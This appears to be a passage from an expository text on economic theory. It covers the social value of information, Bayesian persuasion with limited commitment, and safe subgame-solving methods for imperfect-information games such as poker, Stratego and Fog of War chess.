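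If the traders could bind themselves before learning their values, the mediator could charge a reluctant buyer 25 for an object worth 20 to them, and pay a reluctant seller 75 for one worth 80. At these prices an eager trader expects to gain 37.5 whether they lie or tell the truth, so every beneficial trade can go ahead. Each trader's ex-ante expected gain rises to 17.5. But a reluctant trader expects to lose 2.5, and would refuse to take part if they already knew their value.

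### News that comes too early

If the risks in the insurance example became public before anybody bought a policy, insurers would charge 10 and 50, and everyone's ex-ante expected utility would fall from 8.37 to 8.28, even though the news is accurate and free. The investor who received a free report could only gain from it because the project's payoffs did not depend on what the investor knew, whereas here the news changes the terms that insurers offer.

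Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed this for a market where people trade claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two future states, such as good or bad weather. Once somebody announces the state, nobody can insure against it. Risk-averse people whose endowments differ would therefore pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they have finished trading. An announcement after that does no harm.

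In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone has the same endowment and an expected utility of 9.54. One person who secretly learns the state in advance can raise their expected utility to 10.21 by trading at the old prices. If everyone learns the state, prices adjust, people keep the corn they had, and expected utility stays at 9.54. So people may spend resources to learn something that benefits them only at others' expense.

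The conclusion is weaker when people can act on the news, for instance by changing what they produce, because the gain from better production must be weighed against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a similar trade-off. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder for them to share risk, and under some conditions even free and precise information leaves society worse off.

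### Persuading with less commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication can give the prosecutor a higher payoff than full commitment does. Later researchers have studied how much of the gap between 0 and 60% the prosecutor can close with weaker commitments.

The judge might be unable to check individual reports but still see how many of each kind the prosecutor issues. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a rule credible if the sender cannot gain by changing it in a way that leaves these frequencies the same. If the prosecutor reported "guilty" for everyone, the share of such reports would rise from 60% to 100%, and the judge would notice. The prosecutor could still clear some guilty defendants and accuse equally many innocent ones, but the number of convictions would not change. The rule is therefore credible, as is every rule when the sender cares only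 about the receiver's action.

The result is different for a used-car dealer, even with the same numbers. In Lin and Liu's example, 30% of cars are good, and buyers will pay the fixed price if a car is good with probability at least ½. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With commitment, the dealer would pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, sell 60% of the cars and earn 1.2 on average. But the dealer can fail every good car and pass equally many bad ones instead. Buyers still see 60% of cars pass, and the dealer now earns 1.5. Buyers foresee this, so no car sells under any credible rule. A school that prefers placing good students to placing weak ones has no reason to make such a swap, because it would lose by it.

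Credibility is a fairly weak defence of the prosecutor's rule. The prosecutor neither gains nor loses by swapping reports, and if the accused were mostly innocent, the judge would be wrong to convict.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* instead lets the sender override an official report with some probability, as when a government influences its central bank. The receiver cannot tell whether the report was overridden. A prosecutor who can override the result will always write "guilty". If overrides are possible in 20% of cases, the prosecutor can choose an investigation that accuses only 2/7 of innocent defendants. An innocent defendant then gets a "guilty" report with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7, and the judge still convicts 60% of defendants. Once the chance of an override exceeds 3/7, even a perfectly accurate investigation cannot make a "guilty" report convincing, and convictions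 fall from 60% to zero.

#### Choosing which tests to show

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, drop both the public choice of investigation and the duty to report everything. Their sender privately runs a random number of tests and can show the receiver any of the results, but cannot forge one. If the sender can always run at least one test and cares only about the receiver's action, some equilibrium gives the sender the full commitment payoff. For other senders, the same holds if the receiver has a punishing action that the sender never prefers to the actions chosen under commitment.

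For example, suppose the prosecutor can run one test or two, with equal probability. Each test reads "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 32% of innocent ones. If any test reads "guilty", the prosecutor shows the judge one such result. This happens to an innocent defendant with probability 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.68²), or about 3/7, so the judge again convicts 60% of defendants. A "guilty" result from a single test would raise the judge's belief to 0.57, but the judge's belief rises only to ½ because the prosecutor may have hidden another result. The tests have to be more accurate than the original investigation to make up for this suspicion.

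The equilibrium also requires that the prosecutor can't gain by using another test. Arieli and Stewart's main result uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which lets the judge respond to an unexpected test by assuming that the defendant is probably innocent. Watson's objection to such beliefs seems to apply, since the prosecutor knew nothing about guilt when choosing the test. Arieli and Stewart reply that an unexpected test can change the judge's view of how many tests the prosecutor ran, and so of what the prosecutor is hiding. They also consider a stricter version, in which the judge must accept evidence that rules out innocence. The prosecutor's payoff stays the same, since the judge already convicts every guilty defendant.

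A sender can still get less than the commitment payoff when the receiver thinks the sender could have any of many capacities. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) gives conditions under which this shortfall is at least a fixed amount in every equilibrium. If the receiver is almost sure of the sender's capacity, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly the commitment payoff.

A prosecutor who starts out knowing the truth does worse. If they can prove guilt or innocence but may withhold the proof, they will show proof of guilt whenever it exists, so the judge takes its absence as a sign of innocence and convicts only 30% of defendants. Arieli and Stewart cite a 2025 theorem by Titova and Zhang about informed senders who care only about the receiver's action. Such a sender can obtain the commitment payoff exactly when some optimal rule involves no randomisation and the sender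 would not gain by revealing everything. The prosecutor's best rule fails the first condition because it randomly treats some innocent defendants differently from others. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's game, the prosecutor can choose an investigation that leaves the truth uncertain, so they never have to decide what to do about a defendant they know to be innocent.

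## A poker-like game solved one part at a time

The prosecutor's rule for reporting evidence works because the judge responds to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's responses can penalise a player for deviating from an equilibrium strategy even if no signal gives the player a reason to follow it. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a game called Coin Toss.

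Only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 can then sell the coin or play. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, knowing only that player 1 did not sell. The table gives player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are the negatives of these.

| Coin | Sell | Play, player 2 guesses heads | Play, player 2 guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| tails | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |

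If player 2 guesses heads with probability q, playing is worth 1 − 2q to player 1 with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. When q is below ¼, player 1 does best to play heads and sell tails, which earns ½(1 − 2q) − ¼ = ¼ − q. When q is above ¼, player 1 does best to sell heads and play tails, which earns ¼ + ½(2q − 1) = q − ¼. Player 1's best reply therefore earns |q − ¼|.

Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 only by guessing heads with probability ¼. Player 1 can guarantee 0 by always selling, so the game is worth 0. Player 1 could earn 0.25 if player 2 always guessed tails, and 0.75 if player 2 always guessed heads.

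In equilibrium, player 1 plays equally often with heads and tails, for example by always playing. Otherwise player 2 would do better by always guessing the more likely side. So when player 2 has to guess, each side has probability ½, and either guess has an expected payoff of 0.

At this belief, every value of q is interim optimal and has the same ex-ante utility against player 1's equilibrium strategy. The two valuations therefore agree, but neither selects ¼, because both hold player 1's strategy fixed. The belief of ½ is correct only while player 1 has no reason to treat heads and tails differently, which requires q = ¼. If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 will start selling heads and playing tails. Player 2 will see the same signal as before, but the belief of ½ will be wrong.

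The right q also depends on payoffs that player 1 can no longer get after choosing to play. If selling paid −0.5 with heads and 0.5 with tails, player 2 should guess heads with probability ¾, even though the guessing stage and the belief of ½ would be unchanged. The guessing stage alone is therefore not enough to find player 2's equilibrium strategy.

The exploitability of a strategy is how much more an opponent can earn by replying to it optimally than they would earn in equilibrium. In Coin Toss it is |q − ¼|.

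### Games without hidden information

If player 2 could see the coin, we could solve the game backwards. Player 2 would always guess right, so player 1 would get −1 from playing with either side and would always sell. Once the position is public, the best continuation does not depend on how the players got there or on what they might have earned elsewhere, so we can solve each position separately and replace it with its value.

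Solving a game one part at a time saves a great deal of memory. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, note that cutting a game with S states halfway to the end leaves pieces of about √S states. Researchers had solved checkers, which has 5 × 10²⁰ states, by 2007. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has only 9 × 10¹⁷ states, but it was still unsolved when Burch and colleagues wrote, because no method could divide a game with hidden cards and still guarantee an equilibrium of the whole game. Another team essentially solved it in 2015 without dividing it.

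### Unsafe subgame solving

Programs for large poker games usually compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint. During play, they refine it only for the part of the game that follows the public events so far, such as the bets and the shared cards. Computer scientists call this part a subgame, but unlike in Selten's subgames, the players may not know each other's cards when it begins.

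The simplest method assumes that both players have followed the blueprint, calculates beliefs by Bayes' rule and solves the subgame from those beliefs. Brown and Sandholm use a deliberately poor blueprint for Coin Toss to show how this method can fail. Player 1 plays with probability ¾ after heads and ½ after tails. Player 2 guesses heads with probability ½, guesses tails with probability ¼ and otherwise forfeits, which gives player 1 one unit. Against player 2's strategy, player 1 can earn 0.5 by selling after heads and playing after tails.

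Under the blueprint, when player 2 has to guess, they believe the coin is heads with probability 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, so the method has them always guess heads. This raises exploitability from 0.5 to 0.75. The method is called unsafe because it can make a strategy more exploitable.

The problem remains even with a perfect blueprint. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that when beliefs come from optimal strategies, every continuation can be optimal within the subgame even though some are not optimal in the full game. Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. They started with a nearly exact equilibrium, discarded its strategy for the second betting round and recomputed it with the unsafe method. The resulting strategy was exploitable for about 0.08 chips per hand, however long the computation ran.

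### Re-solving with guaranteed values

Burch and colleagues' alternative makes no assumption about how the opponent has played. It has three steps.

1. For each private signal that the opponent might hold at the start of the subgame, record the most they could earn from there against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, player 1 could earn 0 with heads and ½ with tails.
2. Construct an auxiliary game. Chance deals the private signals with probabilities that reflect the original deal and the re-solving player's own earlier strategy, but not the opponent's. The opponent sees their signal and either takes the recorded value or enters the subgame.
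3. Solve the auxiliary game and use the re-solving player's part of the solution.

The opponent can always take the recorded value, and the re-solving player can always follow the blueprint, which keeps the opponent from getting more. So in any solution, entering the subgame is worth no more to the opponent than the recorded value, whatever signal they hold. The opponent's earlier decisions therefore cannot have become more profitable, so the new strategy is at most as exploitable as the blueprint.

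In Coin Toss, playing must be worth at most 0 with heads, so q must be at least ½, and at most ½ with tails, so q must be at most ¾. Any q in this range meets both conditions and has an exploitability between 0.25 and 0.5. The method guarantees no harm, but it may not improve on the blueprint, which also meets both conditions even with its forfeits.

In Leduc hold'em, re-solving recovered the discarded part of the equilibrium with an error that shrank towards zero as the computation ran longer. Burch and colleagues also tried to improve a crude strategy exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving lowered this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while the unsafe method gave 0.39. However, the unsafe strategy earned about 0.004 chips per hand more against the original crude strategy, the opponent its beliefs are based on.

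### Larger margins and better estimates

In 2016, Matej Moravčík and colleagues proposed maxmargin, a stricter version of re-solving. For each of the opponent's signals, the margin is the recorded value minus the value of entering the subgame. Maxmargin maximizes the smallest margin. In Coin Toss it gives q = ⅝, where both margins are ¼.

Brown and Sandholm improved on this by considering what the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. Against the blueprint, a player 1 with heads gets 0 by playing and 0.5 by selling. Player 2 can therefore let the value of playing with heads rise to 0.5 without making it better than selling, and concentrate on tails. Brown and Sandholm call the difference of 0.5 a gift. Adding it to the recorded value for heads changes the maxmargin solution to q = ½.

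If the same gift applies to several subgames, the program has to divide it among them. Suppose that after player 1 plays, a public coin toss leads to one of two identical guessing stages. Player 2 could always guess tails in one of them, because a player 1 holding heads would reach that stage only half the time. If player 2 did this in both, playing with heads would be worth 1, and player 1 would no longer sell.

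Brown and Sandholm's other improvement replaces the recorded values with estimates of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium. In Coin Toss these values are 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails, and only q = ¼ satisfies both limits. This changes the guarantee. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, then in games without private actions the maxmargin version is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only the subgames.

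The table compares the methods in Coin Toss and in a simplified two-player Texas hold'em with two betting rounds. The poker figures are in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. The coarse blueprint sorts about 1.29 million card situations into 200 groups and treats all situations in a group alike, and the fine one uses 30,000 groups.

| Method | Probability of guessing heads in Coin Toss | Exploitability in Coin Toss | Poker, coarse blueprint | Poker, fine blueprint |
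|---|---|---|---|---|
| blueprint | ½ (forfeits ¼) | 0.5 | 283.7 | 41.4 |
| unsafe solving | 1 | 0.75 | 65.6 | 396.8 |
| re-solving | ½ to ¾ | 0.25 to 0.5 | 179.6 | 23.1 |
| maxmargin | ⅝ | 0.375 | 134.7 | 19.5 |
| maxmargin with gifts | ½ | 0.25 | 134.0 | 18.8 |
| re-solving with estimated values | ¼ | 0 | 52.6 | 30.1 |

Unsafe solving cut the coarse blueprint's exploitability by more than three quarters but made the fine blueprint's almost ten times higher. Combining estimates with gifts and an allowance for errors in the estimates gave an exploitability of 49.3 with the coarse blueprint and 9.8 with the fine one, both lower than in any row of the table.

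#### Solving again as play continues

A blueprint cannot include every possible bet. Earlier programs treated an unexpected bet as if it were a similar one in the blueprint. Nested solving instead solves a new subgame for the actual bet, adds the solution to the blueprint, and does the same for the next unexpected bet. In an experiment where one player could bet an amount missing from the other's blueprint, the older approach was exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 119 for nested maxmargin with gifts. Nested solving does not have the strict guarantee, because the values for an unexpected bet have to be estimated.

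Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used these techniques in January 2017 against four leading specialists in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands.

### Searching over public beliefs

Another approach turns the hidden-information game into one where everything the players know is public. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a card game in which only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee acts for them based on their actual card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both players' cards. This game is strategically identical to the original if the players know each other's strategies.

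The public events together with these probabilities form a public belief state. In Coin Toss, once player 1 has played, the state is the probability p that the coin is heads. Player 2 guesses the more likely side, so the state is worth −|1 − 2p| to player 1. The public history "player 1 played" has no single value, because its value depends on p and can be anything from −1 to 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about poker, where a neural network that estimates values must therefore take the probabilities of both players' cards as input.

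These values are enough to solve player 1's problem. If player 1 plays with probability x after heads and y after tails, the whole game is worth

¼(y − x) − ½|y − x|,

which is highest, at 0, when x = y. The values do not settle player 2's problem. At p = ½ the state is worth 0 whatever player 2 guesses, so a search that starts there could return any q.

ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, avoids this problem by randomising. It solves each subgame by repeated self-play, in which both players' strategies change from round to round and only their average approaches an equilibrium. During a real game, ReBeL stops at a randomly chosen round and takes its beliefs from that round's strategies. In Coin Toss, player 1 might play heads slightly too often in some rounds, which makes heads the best guess, and tails slightly too often in others. Player 2 can then make a definite guess each time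 and still guess heads in about a quarter of all games. The opponent cannot exploit this without knowing which round ReBeL stopped at.

Brown and colleagues prove that this procedure plays an approximate equilibrium on average in two-player zero-sum games. The error shrinks as the value estimates improve and the number of rounds grows. In a version of Liar's Dice with two three-sided dice per player, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.017, compared with 0.002 for a method that solved the whole game at once. In no-limit hold'em it beat the specialist Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 69.

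### Choosing among safe solutions

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, show that an auxiliary game can have infinitely many equilibria with the same value in that game but very different exploitability in the full game. The values of q from ½ to ¾ are an example. The opponent may never enter the subgame in the auxiliary game, so a poor reply to entry does not lower the player's payoff there. The incumbent's threat to fight survived for the same reason.

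Their remedy also resembles earlier ones. They assume that the opponent enters by mistake with a small probability proportional to how often the blueprint would have led there. In tests on three small games, this reduced exploitability by more than 50% in some cases, and the solution was never more exploitable than the blueprint.

The improvement depends on the blueprint. In Coin Toss, the assumption eliminates forfeits but selects q = ¾ because the blueprint's player 1 plays heads more often than tails. Player 1 can still earn 0.5. Kubíček and colleagues also refute the common view that maxmargin is always better than re-solving. Coin Toss is a counterexample because re-solving allows q = ½, which is less exploitable than maxmargin's ⅝.

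### When there is too much to enumerate

Methods based on public information must consider every private signal that the public events allow. A player in Texas hold'em can hold 1,326 different hands, but the board game Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of hidden pieces. Recent programs for games like Stratego therefore use methods with weaker guarantees.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. A full public subgame could contain 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro samples a few hundred positions that fit what it has seen, and ignores a position if it knows that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. An ignored position can matter to the right decision, so the method is not always sound in theory. Obscuro still scored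 85% over 1,000 games against the previous best program, and it is stronger than the best human players.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, a program for Stratego. Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, estimates the value of each move, and then adjusts its trained strategy by one small step, without solving a subgame. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

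A single small step limits how much exploitability can rise, but it also limits the improvement. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that a program can take many steps if it is penalized for moving away from a fixed reference strategy. If the reference has exploitability ε and the penalty has weight η, the solution lies within ε/η of the reference, on a suitable measure of distance. A program that starts near equilibrium therefore stays near it. When the program uses the blueprint's beliefs in one subgame, the limit on exploitability covers only that subgame, and exploitability in the full game can rise further.

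In the large test games, unsafe solving often won more against the blueprint than safe re-solving did. A win rate against one opponent does not measure exploitability, which nobody can compute in games of that size.

### More than two players

The safety guarantees require two players with opposed interests. With three or more, a change in one player's strategy can move value from one opponent to another, so an opponent's gain no longer equals the re-solving player's loss. The program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019 without such guarantees.

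Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, re-solved subgames of two small three-player poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. They measured the most any player could gain by changing only their own strategy, which is the smallest ε for which the players' strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. They counted an update as harmful if it raised this gain by more than 0.02 antes. Standard re-solving was harmful in 29% of updates in Kuhn poker and 2% in Leduc.

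Li and Huang test each solution after solving the subgame, instead of preventing harm while solving it. They calculate each opponent's best reply within the subgame and derive an upper limit on how far the gain from deviating could have risen. If the limit exceeds 0.02, the player keeps the blueprint. The test rejected every harmful update, but also many harmless ones. It accepted 41% of standard re-solving updates in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc. With six players, the test took about 27 seconds per update, compared with 170 minutes for re-solving. The test requires solving the subgame to its end, so it does not yet cover programs that stop early and estimate the remaining value.
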